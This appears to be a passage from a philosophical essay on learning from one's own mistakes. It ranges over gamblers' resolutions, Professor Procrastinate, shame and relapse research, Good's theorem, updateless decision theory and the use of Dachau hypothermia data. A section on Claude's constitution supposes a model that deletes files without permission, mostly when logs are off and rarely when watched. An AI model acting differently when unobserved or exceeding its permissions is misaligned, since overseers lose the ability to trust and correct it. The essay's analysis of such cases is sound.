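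*Evidentialists* hold that people should believe what their evidence supports, including about themselves. On this view, the gambler's credence that he will last a month should be about 0.1, unless he has reason to think that this attempt is different. A bookmaker taking bets on him would start from the same figure. The gambler has the same evidence as the bookmaker, so it is hard to see what would entitle him to a higher credence.

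Richard Moran argued in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) that a gambler who thinks about himself only in this way is evading something. If he asks how strong his resolve is, as he might ask about a rope, he treats it as something that will hold or break whatever he does. But his resolve lasts only as long as he stands by it. The prediction may also give him an excuse to gamble tonight, since he is sure he will go back eventually. Moran thought that the gambler still has to make the decision, whatever his history. He did not recommend forgetting that history, which would be another way for the gambler to deceive himself.

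Marušić (2012), in *Belief and Difficult Action*, goes further and argues that people should sometimes believe against their evidence. He considers someone who decides to give up smoking after reading in a medical journal that most ex-smokers needed several attempts, often eight to ten. If she believes that she will succeed, she believes something that her evidence makes doubtful. If she tells her friends that she has decided to quit but will probably fail, she does not seem to have made a serious decision. Two plausible principles conflict here:

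1. If someone has evidence that a claim is likely to be false, she should not believe it.
2. A decision is serious only if the person believes that she will do what she has decided to do.

The same conflict arises for promises, which seem insincere unless the person making them believes she will keep them. Someone who promises to stay married for life faces this conflict if she knows the divorce rate.

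Marušić abandons the first principle for actions that are up to the agent. In his sense, an action is up to a person if she can fail to do it only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking meets this condition, but getting into Yale Law School doesn't, because an applicant can do her best and still lose to better candidates. When an action is up to someone, he thinks, she should settle whether she will do it by weighing the reasons for and against doing it. If the reasons favour quitting and a smoker decides to quit, she should believe that she will.

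His test does pick out an important difference. Suppose a second gambler is sure to stop if he gets a place in a clinic, and the clinic gives places by lottery to one applicant in ten. His chance of stopping is also 0.1, but he can only wait for the draw, whereas the first gambler failed nine times because he walked back in each time.

Marušić partly accepts the objection that this view licenses wishful thinking. But he replies that wanting something is not enough, because the belief must come from sound reasoning about what to do and can concern only what is up to the believer. A smoker may not decide to believe that her lungs are healthy, and evidence that quitting is hard should affect whether she decides to quit and how she goes about it. Still, he applies the view even to a prediction that comes from God. In the Gospels, Christ tells Saint Peter that Peter will deny him three times,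 and Peter insists that he will not. Marušić thinks Peter is right to persist and not to believe the prediction. He concedes that this is uncomfortable and that agents must sometimes forgo self-knowledge.

A gambler who has resolved to quit may plan badly if he ignores his chance of failure. Many casinos will bar a customer who asks them to, but he has little to gain by asking if he believes that he will stay away anyway. Marušić could reply that a ban would make staying away easier, which is some reason to ask for it. But suppose the gambler's friends all meet at the casino and he would miss them. If he ignores his chance of failure, he could reasonably decide to keep seeing them there and rely on effort. The ban is worth the loss of their company because his chance of failure is high. Even if he can fail only by ceasing to try, he should still take that chance into account, because his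 record shows how often he ceases to try.

Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, defends evidentialism and argues that it forbids less than it seems to. On this view, promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but people's evidence often supports success at things that they or many others have failed to do. If nine of a gambler's last ten attempts to quit failed, but he has now moved to another town and given his bank cards to his sister, those changes are also evidence about whether he will succeed this time. Such evidence makes many ordinary resolutions reasonable, but a gambler who has decided to quit and changed nothing else doesn't have it.

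Richard Holton offers a middle position in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), where he describes a resolution as an intention that someone forms partly to withstand desires they expect to have later. The gambler knows that one more game will seem harmless once he is near the table, and he resolves now because he does not trust the judgment he will make then. Holton thinks it is rational for the gambler not to reopen the question at the table. He should reconsider if circumstances change so much that the resolution no longer serves its purpose, but not merely because he feels the temptation he resolved to resist. He also does not have to be sure of success, because on Holton's view people can intend to do something without believing that they will do it. So the gambler can use a credence of 0.1 when he arranges his finances and still refuse to think about it at the casino door.

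Marušić objects that someone who intends to quit but believes she will probably fail is inconsistent if she plans as though she will succeed. This seems too strict. A smoker can book a table in the non-smoking section because it improves her chances, and also keep a helpline number in case she slips. A drawback of Holton's position is that the gambler cannot sincerely assure his wife that he will never gamble again. He can tell her that he has resolved not to and what he has done to make keeping that resolution more likely, and she would arguably be better off knowing this.

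### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made a related problem famous in 1986. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He is the best person to write the review and has the time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone adequate. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining 5, and accepting without writing it 0. PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* gives the general form of such cases: someone could do a thing well, badly or not at all, and would in fact do it badly, which is the worst of the three.

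*Actualists* hold that what he ought to do now depends on what he would actually do later. If he accepted, he would not write the review, so accepting would lead to a value of 0 and declining to a value of 5. They conclude that he ought to decline. *Possibilists* hold that he ought to do his part in the best course of action open to him. That course is to accept and then write the review, which has a value of 10 and which only his own choices would prevent, so they conclude that he ought to accept.

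Procrastinate cannot be certain that he would fail. He has delivered 2 reviews out of 10, so if he takes that as his chance of delivering this one, the expected value of accepting is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0, or 2. Accepting would beat declining only if he had a better than even chance of writing the review. Some philosophers think that a free choice requires an open future, in which case there may not yet be a fact about whether he would write it. *Probabilism* offers them an alternative to both actualism and possibilism, based on how probable his later choices are.

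The problem with possibilism is that if the reviewer follows it, the editor will probably get no review. A possibilist can add that he ought to decline *if* he is not going to write it, but then this addition is the advice he needs. The problem with actualism is that it lets people's faults excuse them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a woman could go to her ex-partner's wedding and be pleasant, but would in fact choose to get drunk and ruin it. Actualists say that she should decline, which sounds sensible. But suppose she has promised to drive an elderly aunt there. If ruining the wedding would be worse than stranding the aunt, actualists must say that she ought to break her promise, although she could go and stay sober. Jackson and Pargetter could still criticise her, because they held that someone like her ought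 to go *and* behave well, though they denied that this implies she ought to go.

Whether Procrastinate should accept depends largely on what he can settle on the day the invitation arrives. He can decline at once, but writing the review will take weeks, and like the gambler he will have to keep deciding to do it. Douglas Portmore's view, *securitism*, builds on this point. It holds, roughly, that he should accept if some intention he could form that day would ensure that he writes the review, and decline if no such intention would last. His record suggests that his intentions rarely last, but it also shows that they sometimes do.

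He may be able to change his options. Suppose he gives a colleague a deposit, which she will donate to a cause he detests if he misses the deadline. This raises his chance of writing the review to 8 in 10, but the trouble and worry reduce the value of accepting by 1. Accepting is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, which is more than declining is worth. Alternatively, the editor could arrange for a second reviewer to step in if no draft arrives by June. If the substitute's late review is worth 4, accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, even though Procrastinate is no more reliable than before.

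If he simply believed that he would write the review, he would see no point in paying the deposit, since accepting would seem to be worth 10 without it and 9 with it. A strict possibilist has a similar difficulty, because the best course open to him is still to accept and write the review without a deposit. To see that the deposit is worth having, the reviewer has to treat his own future conduct partly as a colleague would. But once he has accepted and is at his desk with the book, a 20% chance of success is no reason to stop writing.

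### "I did a bad thing" and "I am a bad person"

Someone with a record like the gambler's may draw a conclusion about his whole character. Psychologists often use this step to distinguish shame from guilt. A person who feels guilt thinks "I did a bad thing", while a person who feels shame thinks "I am a bad person". The second thought goes well beyond the evidence of a single act, since people of very different character skip a test or tell a lie. It also gives a doctor less guidance on what to change than the conclusion that she skips tests at the end of long shifts.

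Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014), in *Two Faces of Shame*, studied whether proneness to guilt, to shame and to blaming other people predicts later crime. They measured these tendencies in 476 inmates soon after the inmates arrived at a county jail outside Washington, D.C. They interviewed 332 of them about arrests and crimes a year after release, and obtained official arrest records for 446. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in that first year. Proneness to shame did not predict reoffending overall.

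Two opposite tendencies seem to lie behind the lack of an overall difference. Shame-prone inmates were more likely to blame others, and inmates who blamed others were more likely to reoffend. When the researchers allowed for this, shame-prone inmates were somewhat less likely to reoffend. According to Pacific Standard's *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend?*, the researchers suggested that some ex-offenders who feel ashamed may withdraw from others, including friends who commit crimes, or use the time to think. Both tendencies depended mainly on the wish to hide that comes with shame, rather than on the judgment "I am a bad person". So the study gives only limited support to the idea that condemning oneself leads to further wrongdoing.

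It also does not show that making someone feel guilty will keep them out of jail. The researchers measured lasting tendencies but did not change them, and people prone to guilt may differ in other ways that affect reoffending. The distinction is also less clear than the two slogans imply. *When style meets strategy* describes more recent work that treats guilt and shame as overlapping experiences whose effects depend on context. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* criticises the view that guilt is useful and shame harmful. It points out that Tangney and Stuewig themselves thought some shame was better than none for offenders, and asks why this would be true only of them.

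Research by Conway and Peetz comes closer to testing the effect of how people describe their wrongs to themselves. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* reports their finding that people who recalled a past wrong in specific terms went on to do more to help others, as though making up for it, while those who recalled it in abstract terms tended to act consistently with it.

### After a first lapse

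Research on addiction raises the same question when someone has just broken a resolution. *Relapse Prevention*, an overview of the psychologist Alan Marlatt's model, distinguishes a *lapse*, such as a first drink after a period of abstinence, from a *relapse*, a return to uncontrolled drinking. A lapse greatly increases the risk of relapse but does not make it inevitable. The model includes the *abstinence violation effect*, the drinker's reaction to the lapse and to what she thinks caused it. She is more likely to give up trying if she concludes that she has no willpower and will never stop, but if she concludes that she could not cope with a particular situation, such as a party, she can learn to handle the next one better. *Relapse dynamics during smoking cessation* (Kirchner, Shiffman and Wileyto, 2011) notes that treatment programmes commonly assume that such reactions drive people from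 lapse to relapse.

This assumption is hard to test, because people with little willpower may lapse more, relapse more and think worse of themselves, all for the same reason. *Lapse-induced Surges in Craving Influence Relapse in Adult Smokers* (2011) reports an experiment that removed part of this problem by assigning the lapse at random. After 63 smokers had gone 48 hours without smoking, the researchers had some of them smoke two cigarettes in half an hour while the others waited. Those assigned to smoke went on to relapse, defined as seven days of smoking in a row, at about twice the rate of the others. With so few participants, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from barely above 1 to over 4.

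The smokers in this experiment learned nothing about their willpower from the lapse, because the researchers had told them to smoke. They still relapsed sooner, partly because the cigarettes brought on bursts of craving. So a smoker who has just lapsed is right to think she is in more danger than she was yesterday. She would be wrong to assume that the danger comes entirely from a weakness of character the lapse exposed. If she attributes it mostly to craving, she can look for ways to get through the next few days.

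Confidence also matters, though it is less clear why. In one study, 305 smokers who had quit used palmtop computers to record each day how confident they were of staying off cigarettes. After a lapse, these ratings predicted relapse, even when the researchers allowed for how much each person was then smoking. Loss of confidence may have weakened people's efforts, as Marlatt's model implies. Or the smokers may simply have predicted their own behaviour well, as an evidentialist would recommend.

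A pessimistic prediction can support a resolution. In interviews for *Vaping as an alternative to smoking relapse following brief lapse*, some former smokers said that one cigarette would put them straight back to smoking, because that had happened in earlier attempts. This belief helped some of them stay abstinent. They could believe this and still firmly expect not to smoke, because the prediction was only about what they would do if they smoked. But the same belief could do harm after a lapse, because a smoker might conclude that she has already failed.

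### Mistakes in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct the company wants from Claude, its family of language models. Anthropic uses the document in training and expects to revise it. As of June 2026, it included a passage headed "Flaws and mistakes", which accepted that Claude can make mistakes, including serious ones. Anthropic wants Claude to take ownership of them and try to learn from them, as an ethically mature adult would, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment. Anthropic's reason is that people who are anxious about failing often behave worse, because fear distorts their judgment.

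Anthropic also expects parts of Claude's character and conduct not to match the document, because its training methods are imperfect. If Claude finds evidence of such a flaw, the company hopes it will keep its deeper commitment to safe and ethical behaviour rather than conclude that the commitment is flimsy or unreal. Anthropic describes the commitment as "partly a matter of Claude's choice and self-interpretation", rather than something Claude's nature has already settled. Sartre's gambler is in a similar position, because he cannot tell from his past alone whether he will keep his resolution.

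There may be another reason for this advice. Anthropic says that training Claude even in quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on its understanding of who it is. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that isn't in the person's interest, might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person. Language models can also make more errors after reading their own earlier errors. So a model that took one lie as proof that it was dishonest might lie more. If so, a model would have some reason not to draw that conclusion from weak evidence.

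However, the case for deciding rather than predicting is weaker for a language model than for the gambler. On Marušić's test, an action is up to an agent only if the agent cannot fail while it keeps trying. A model may state a falsehood because its training data contained it, or delete the wrong file because it misread an instruction. Firmer resolve would prevent neither mistake, so an estimate of how often such mistakes happen should come from the model's record. The gambler can also remember his resolution the next day, whereas Claude, as Anthropic notes, can lack persistent memory. When it does, a resolution it makes in one conversation will have no effect on the next unless somebody stores it or trains the model on it.

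Steadiness becomes a failure to update when a model ignores its past failings in predicting what it will do. Suppose testers find that a model deletes files without permission in 5 of 100 trials. The model can remain committed to asking first. But if a user asks whether it is safe to leave the model alone with her only copy of a manuscript, it would mislead her by mentioning the commitment and leaving out the 5%. Anthropic leaves room for this, since it hopes that Claude will keep its commitments despite its flaws only "where accurate and authentic".

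Now suppose the model deletes files in 60 of 100 trials, nearly always when deletion saves effort and the logs are off, and almost never when someone is watching. Ignorance and clumsiness would not explain that pattern. The best explanation would be that the model lacks the commitment it professes, and it would be a mistake to call the deletions lapses from that commitment. The model could still adopt the commitment from then on. Anthropic allows for this when it hopes that Claude will choose safety and ethics as ideals even if its conduct does not yet fit them. But given the model's record, its choosing an ideal today is poor evidence that it will stop deleting files tomorrow.

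Anthropic does not rely on Claude's resolve alone. It asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning, because training may have given it flawed values or mistaken views. Oversight is somewhat like the gambler's ban from the casino, since people can step in when the resolution fails. But the casino can enforce its ban even if the gambler no longer wants to stop, whereas oversight depends partly on Claude's willingness to accept it, which comes from the same imperfect training. In the post introducing the document, Anthropic told readers to keep in mind that its models may not behave as it intends, and promised to report where they don't in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. A user with a manuscript to protect should give those reports more weight than the model's description of its own commitments.

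## Whether it can be rational to refuse to learn from a mistake

Suppose the hospital offers to review the case of the man who bled and tell the doctor what it finds, but she would rather not know. Most people would tell her to listen. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal agent never expects to do worse by listening, provided listening is free. The agent must update by conditionalization and maximise *expected utility*, which is the average value of an act's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

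### Good's theorem

The doctor now has to choose a dose for a second patient, who is much like the first. In state 1, the first man bled because of something peculiar to him, and the second patient can safely take the full dose, A. In state 2, patients of this kind clear the drug slowly and do better on a reduced dose, B. Dose A is worth 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and dose B is worth 4 and 8. Her credence in state 1 is 0.7. If the review will tell her which state she is in, she has four possible policies:

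| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A whatever the review finds | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Give B whatever the review finds | 4 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Give A in state 1 and B in state 2 | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |
| Give B in state 1 and A in state 2 | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |

If she chooses now, she can only give everyone A or everyone B, so the best she can expect is 7. If she hears the review first, she can expect 9.4, so the review is worth 2.4 to her.

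Good's theorem generalises this. Let E stand for each thing she might learn, a for each act open to her, and EU for expected utility:

Σ P(E) × max EU(a | E) ≥ max EU(a)

The left side is the expected value of learning first and then choosing the best act, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. The proof starts with the act that looks best now. That act's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible finding. After any finding she can still choose that act, so the best act at that point is at least as good. The average on the left therefore cannot be lower than the value on the right. As Schwarz puts it in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

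The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive. If the review identifies the right state 80% of the time, and she allows for its errors, hearing it raises her expected value from 7 to about 8.1. There is still a 14% chance that the patient could safely take the full dose and the review leads her to reduce it. If the review is right only 60% of the time, hearing it neither raises nor lowers her expected value, because she would give A whatever it found. A finding of state 2 would lower her credence in state 1 only to 0.61, and A remains the better dose as long as that credence is above 0.57.

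### When ignorance can be the better choice

The theorem applies only to evidence that can be gathered without loss. If the second patient has to go untreated while the doctor waits for the review, and the harm from the delay exceeds 2.4, the doctor should choose now. Knowledge can also spoil the thing a person is choosing. In one of Schwarz's examples, a reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. If she reads a plot summary first, she will no longer enjoy the novel and will have to settle for the biography.

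A less obvious condition of Good's proof is that the agent must be certain of responding to the evidence correctly. Neth points this out in *Rational Aversion to Information* and argues that nobody should be certain of it, since a stroke, for instance, could impair anyone's reasoning. Even an agent who will conditionalize perfectly may have reason to doubt it beforehand. Suppose the doctor expects to treat the 60% review as infallible. She will then give the wrong dose 40% of the time, and her expected value falls to 6.76, below the 7 she would get by not listening. Outcome bias gives real doctors a reason to worry about such errors.

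Some theories of rational choice allow people to avoid evidence because they dislike risk. In Lara Buchak's theory, an agent may give extra weight to the worst results, apart from any tendency to value each further dollar less. The agent starts with the value of the worst result and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(x) = x, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², improvements that are less than certain count for less than they do in expected utility.

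Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, apply the theory to a lottery with 100 tickets. Ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay $2,000, and the rest pay $1,000. Someone with r(x) = x² who values money in proportion to its amount rates the lottery at:

0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1

She therefore prefers a sure $1,000. But if she learns that her ticket is one of the first 11, she will value the lottery at about $1,653 and choose it. If she learns that her ticket is one of the others, both options pay $1,000. Looking first therefore gives her the same payoffs as choosing the lottery, which she currently thinks is worse than the sure $1,000, so she would pay up to $9.90 to avoid looking.

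Buchak concluded in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that it can be rational not to look at evidence when the possible gains do not make up for the risk of being misled. Critics think that paying to stay ignorant is absurd and count it against her theory. Neth's argument weakens this objection, since people who maximise expected utility may also have to refuse free evidence. But risk aversion would not justify the doctor in refusing a review that settles which state she is in, because in either state she would do at least as well with the review as without it. With r(x) = x², the review raises her best value from 4.9 to nearly 9.

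Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, describe a stranger exception. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can be in any of 60 positions. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. She can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, she thinks each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so she buys neither. Suppose she looks and the hand is at 53. She can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54. Two of the three are even, so she bets on even and loses. Wherever the hand is, looking would lead her to buy the losing bet. She knows this in advance, so she should not look.

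To correct for the problem by betting against whatever the glance suggests, she would need to know exactly what evidence the glance has given her, and if she knew that, she could work out the position of the hand. Ahmed and Salow argue that she can have evidence without knowing precisely what it is. They accept that the example fails if a glance makes her much more confident of the middle position than of its neighbours. Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, thinks that this description of the clock must be wrong, because evidence that reliably points away from the truth could not be a guide to anything. He proposes a principle called *Trust*, on which a claim is at least 80% likely to be true if the evidence makes it at least 80% likely, and similarly for other percentages.

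Even if Ahmed and Salow are right, whether a glance at the dial can mislead depends on what the bets are about. If the bets were on which half of the dial the hand was in, the same glance would always favour the winning bet. A doctor with a hazy memory of her mistake could be misled in this way only if the right lesson depended on details too fine for her to recall.

Other people may also react to what someone knows. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld included cases of this kind when they asked in 2008 whether ignorance could be worth paying for. Suppose a doctor who hears the review and then harms another patient will face heavier damages than one who never heard it. If the expected extra damages outweigh what she gains from the review, she has a selfish reason not to hear it, unless a court would decide that she should have known anyway. This is consistent with Good, who assumed that looking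 has no effect on how well any act turns out. The second patient's prospects would still be better if the doctor listened.

Good's theorem also doesn't show that everyone else should hear the evidence because, as Neth notes, the argument fails when one person decides whether another should learn something before acting. For example, a hospital might reasonably expect a frightened doctor to draw the wrong lesson from a review that its pharmacists would use well.

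Ahmed and Salow suggest a principle that avoids many of these difficulties. They think a rational agent will make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so freely, even if she never learns the answer. The doctor could ask a pharmacist to read the review and dispense A in state 1 and B in state 2. She would get the full 9.4 with no chance of misreading the review. The gambler at the clock could have a machine read the hand exactly and place the bet. The owner of the lottery ticket could choose the sure $1,000 whatever her ticket turned out to be. She loses nothing by having the further options, because she compares whole policies in advance and may choose one that ignores the answer.

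### Not believing, and not acting on what one believes

Someone who has already heard the evidence can still refuse to learn from it, either by not believing it or by believing it and keeping her old policy. Good's theorem is only about whether to look at evidence, so neither it nor its exceptions settle whether refusing in either way can be rational.

A doctor who gives a review little weight because its authors are careless is still weighing the evidence. She would be refusing to believe it if she thought the review made state 2 nearly certain but kept her credence in state 1 at 0.7. Her wish to avoid a delay or a lawsuit might have justified not asking for the review, but it is not evidence about which state she is in.

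Good consequences can justify a decision not to collect evidence much more easily than they can justify ignoring evidence one already has. Campbell-Moore and Salow illustrate the difference with a bribe. Someone has weak evidence for a claim, and a powerful person promises to reveal the truth later if she ignores that evidence for now and keeps her credence at 0.5. The bargain would leave her better informed in the end, but 0.5 still doesn't seem to be the rational credence for her to have today. By contrast, it is sensible not to run a quick test that would destroy the only sample and prevent a better test.

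Believing the evidence and keeping the old policy is often reasonable. If the 60% review points to state 2, the doctor should lower her credence and still give dose A. But if a reliable review finds state 2 and she believes it, dose A has an expected value near 0 and dose B near 8. Giving A then seems perverse. Holton's gambler acts a little like this when he sticks to his resolution at the casino door, but he has a special reason, which is that he distrusts the judgment he will make there. *Updateless decision theory*, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed on the website LessWrong, allows an agent to keep to an earlier policy without such distrust.

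### The counterfactual mugging

The usual illustration comes from Vladimir Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being who never lies and predicts people's choices perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays $10,000, but only to someone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and paying the $100 will bring no later reward.

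Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying means losing $100 for certain. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the two standard decision theories, causal and evidential, both recommend refusing. Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would bring about and evidential decision theory by what it would indicate, but both take it as given that the coin landed tails. Updateless decision theory recommends paying.

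An updateless agent knows that the coin landed tails, and her policy can prescribe different acts for heads and tails. But she chooses the policy using the probabilities she had before she saw the coin, and then does what it prescribes for the side she sees.

This makes no difference in most decisions. The doctor's best policy, by her original credence of 0.7, is to give A in state 1 and B in state 2, so an updateless doctor who learns that she is in state 2 gives B, as a conditionalizing one does. Her result in each state depends only on what she does in that state, so she can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each state separately. The mugging is different because what someone receives on heads depends on what she would do on tails.

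Someone who loses a favourable bet can defend it by saying that she did not know how the coin would land. The person who pays Omega already knows, so if she is right to pay, it must be for some other reason.

Her defenders can point out that she would gladly have signed a contract before the toss, and that since then she has learned only which side came up. Her aims are the same, so it would be odd for her to need a contract to do what she planned. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued, according to LessWrong, that most people agree to pay if they think of Omega as a regular part of their surroundings. Over 100 meetings, someone who always pays can expect to gain $495,000. But repeating the meetings partly changes the problem, because paying today may then earn money later, which even a causal decision theorist can count as a reason to pay.

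A symmetric version avoids that problem. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had landed the other way. People who would pay either way always gain $9,900, while people who would refuse either way always get nothing, so the refusers cannot blame their poorer result on luck.

Opponents reply that in the original case nobody receives the $10,000, because the coin landed tails, and the payment benefits only a person who might have existed. They can also deny that the refuser's rule is to blame for her missing the $4,950. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory in other puzzles by arguing that a rule is not defective if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. On this view, the person who refuses Omega would have signed the contract and was merely unlucky not to have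 the chance. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this defence has surprising implications for other debates and should be rejected.

It is also risky to infer that a choice is rational from the fact that people disposed to make it end up richer. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box for people who will take only that box, and nothing in it for people who will also take a thousand dollars in plain view. Schwarz compares this with "Newcomb's Revenge", in which the predictor favours people who take both. Similarly, a rival to Omega might give $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega's request. An updateless agent can respond by weighing the two by how likely she thought she was to meet each. Paying is then the better policy if she thought the chance of meeting the rival instead of Omega was less than about one in three.

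But that answer depends heavily on her earlier credences, and it is unclear which ones she should use. She could use those she had just before the toss, before she had heard of Omega, or before she knew much about anything. This is a problem for someone trying to learn from mistakes, because her earlier credences may themselves have been mistaken. Suppose she once thought that Omega-like beings were common because a friend told her so, and she now knows he was joking. If she chooses her policy by the credences she had then, she may pay for a gamble that she no longer thinks was ever worth taking.

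Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes that theories of this kind are about which commitments to make, and so do not compete with theories about which act is rational now. This seems to fit the mugging well. Before the toss, it is a mistake not to commit to paying if one can. It is much less clear that someone who made no commitment, and now knows the coin landed tails, makes a mistake by keeping her $100.

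Updateless choice gives the doctor little excuse to keep giving dose A after a reliable review has found state 2. No one has rewarded her for being the sort of doctor who would ignore the review, so she does worse by ignoring it whether she judges her policy before the review or after. The case could be different for a hospital if a doctor had learned something useful by experimenting on patients without their consent. If other doctors expect the hospital to use such results, some may be tempted to run similar experiments. Apart from any moral reason to refuse, the hospital might therefore do better with a policy of not using such results, even when it believes this one and could use it to help patients.

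## Whether it is wrong to keep what a harm has taught

A hospital may have a moral reason to refuse the results of experiments on patients who never consented, apart from the risk of tempting other doctors to do the same. Many people think this reason would hold even if nobody else ever heard about the results. The best-documented dispute on this question concerns German doctors' experiments on prisoners at the Dachau concentration camp during the Second World War.

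### The Dachau experiments

German pilots who came down in the North Sea soon died of cold, some of them after rescue boats had picked them up. The air force wanted to know how long a man could survive in the water and how best to warm him afterwards. In August 1942, a physiology professor named Holzlöhner and two other doctors, Finke and Rascher, began experimenting on prisoners to find out.

Pozos's *Nazi Hypothermia Research* describes how the Nazi experimenters put prisoners in a tank of water at between 2 and 12°C, some in flying suits and some naked, and recorded their temperature, heartbeat and blood chemistry as they cooled. The experimenters tried to revive some of the prisoners with hot baths, heated sleeping bags, blankets or massage, or by forcing women prisoners to lie naked against them. According to the Nuremberg trial record in the Mazal Library, two Russian officers were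 still conscious after two hours in the water. When another prisoner tried to give them an anaesthetic, Rascher threatened him with a pistol, and both officers died.

Nobody knows how many people died in Rascher's hypothermia experiments. The US Army's report lists 107 experiments and at least 13 deaths. Rascher's assistant said there were 280 to 300 victims, of whom 80 to 90 died, and Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte's *Hypothermia experiments* also gives a figure of almost 90 deaths.

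The Dachau doctors concluded that a hot bath was the best way to rewarm a chilled man and that body warmth did little. They also found that a man's core temperature keeps falling after he leaves the water, which seemed to explain the deaths on the rescue boats. Most of what they reported was already known from animals. A German researcher had recently shown that rapid warming revived chilled guinea pigs, as a Russian had reported in 1894. Pozos thinks the doctors could have learned most of the rest by cooling volunteers by two or three degrees, with no risk of killing them.

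Leo Alexander, an American army doctor, investigated the experiments in 1945 and wrote the army's report. NOVA quotes his advice that American air-sea rescue services should adopt rapid warming at once, though he later decided that the results were unreliable. Other researchers compared the prisoners' cooling curves with those of American pilots who had survived in cold water, or cited the data in work on heart surgery. *How Should We Regard Information Gathered in Nazi Experiments?* (Caplan, 2021) reports that armed forces in many countries used the data. According to an article in The Conversation, scientific papers cited Alexander's report from the 1950s to the 1980s without mentioning where the data came from.

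In the late 1980s, Pozos, who studied hypothermia in volunteers, proposed to publish the data from the Nazi hypothermia experiments openly. The *New England Journal of Medicine* turned him down. It later published *Nazi Science* (Berger, 1990), which found the experiments unsound. The doctors had followed no orderly protocol and used inadequate methods. Many of their conclusions did not follow from the facts they reported, and there was evidence that someone had falsified data.

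Pozos disagrees. He points out that Holzlöhner and Finke were trained scientists and that physiologists in 1942 often published studies of a few subjects without statistics. The part of the cooling curves in which nobody died matches the records of the American pilots. Later researchers cooled consenting volunteers less deeply and also found that body warmth is a poor treatment and that alcohol does not speed up cooling.

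These replications show that some of the Dachau results were true, but they also make those results unnecessary, because a doctor can cite the volunteer studies instead. Only the results at lethal temperatures have no substitute, and nobody can ethically check them. If Berger is right that the report contains falsified data, its accuracy at survivable temperatures gives little reason to trust the rest. In *Ethics in scientific communication* (1994), Berger complained that for almost fifty years scientists had endorsed the experiments without examining them, often relying on one another's citations. He advised scientists to check whether tainted data are reliable before asking ethicists whether they may use them.

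Poor data can also affect medicine after people have forgotten the source. The Dachau doctors suggested that the continuing fall in core temperature could cause dangerous heart rhythms. Mydske and Thomassen (2020), in *Is prehospital use of active external warming dangerous for patients*, suspect that this idea survives in warnings against actively warming patients before they reach hospital. They screened 2,302 articles and found no evidence of acceptable quality that the practice is dangerous. Dachau cannot be the only source of the fear, since a surgeon in Napoleon's army gave a similar warning. But many papers that warned against the practice cited nothing, so it is hard to tell how much of the fear came from Dachau.

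### If the data were good

A cruel experimenter can still keep accurate records, so Berger's finding does not make the moral question unnecessary, though some people hope it does. A physiologist told Pozos that conditions in a concentration camp preclude science as we understand it. If that were true of all cruel research, nobody would have to choose between sound data and respect for the victims. Pozos came to reject this view, even though he thinks the Dachau data should not serve as a scientific benchmark. The US Environmental Protection Agency faced the moral question when it considered German data on phosgene, a poison gas that also escapes in industrial accidents. According to The Conversation, the agency rejected the data although they could have helped save people exposed by accident.

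Suppose a set of results is sound, would save lives, and cannot be obtained any other way. Whether anyone may use them is a different question from whether anyone should preserve them. German scientists told Alexander that they knew of no experiments on people, and admitted what they knew only after the Americans found Himmler's papers. If someone had destroyed the records out of respect for the dead, the perpetrators could have denied what they did more easily. It is also hard to discredit data without repeating them. The letter *Nazi science* (1991) complained that the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had opposed publishing the Dachau results, published them at length in Berger's article.

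### Reasons to reject the results

One argument for rejection, based on complicity, is that it is wrong to take part in a crime and that someone who uses the results of a crime takes part in it. Hardly anyone denies the first premise. The second seems false of a researcher in 1985, because nothing she does can contribute to deaths in 1942. It would be true of somebody who had promised the experimenters in advance to buy their results, just as a dealer who orders stolen paintings shares responsibility for the thefts.

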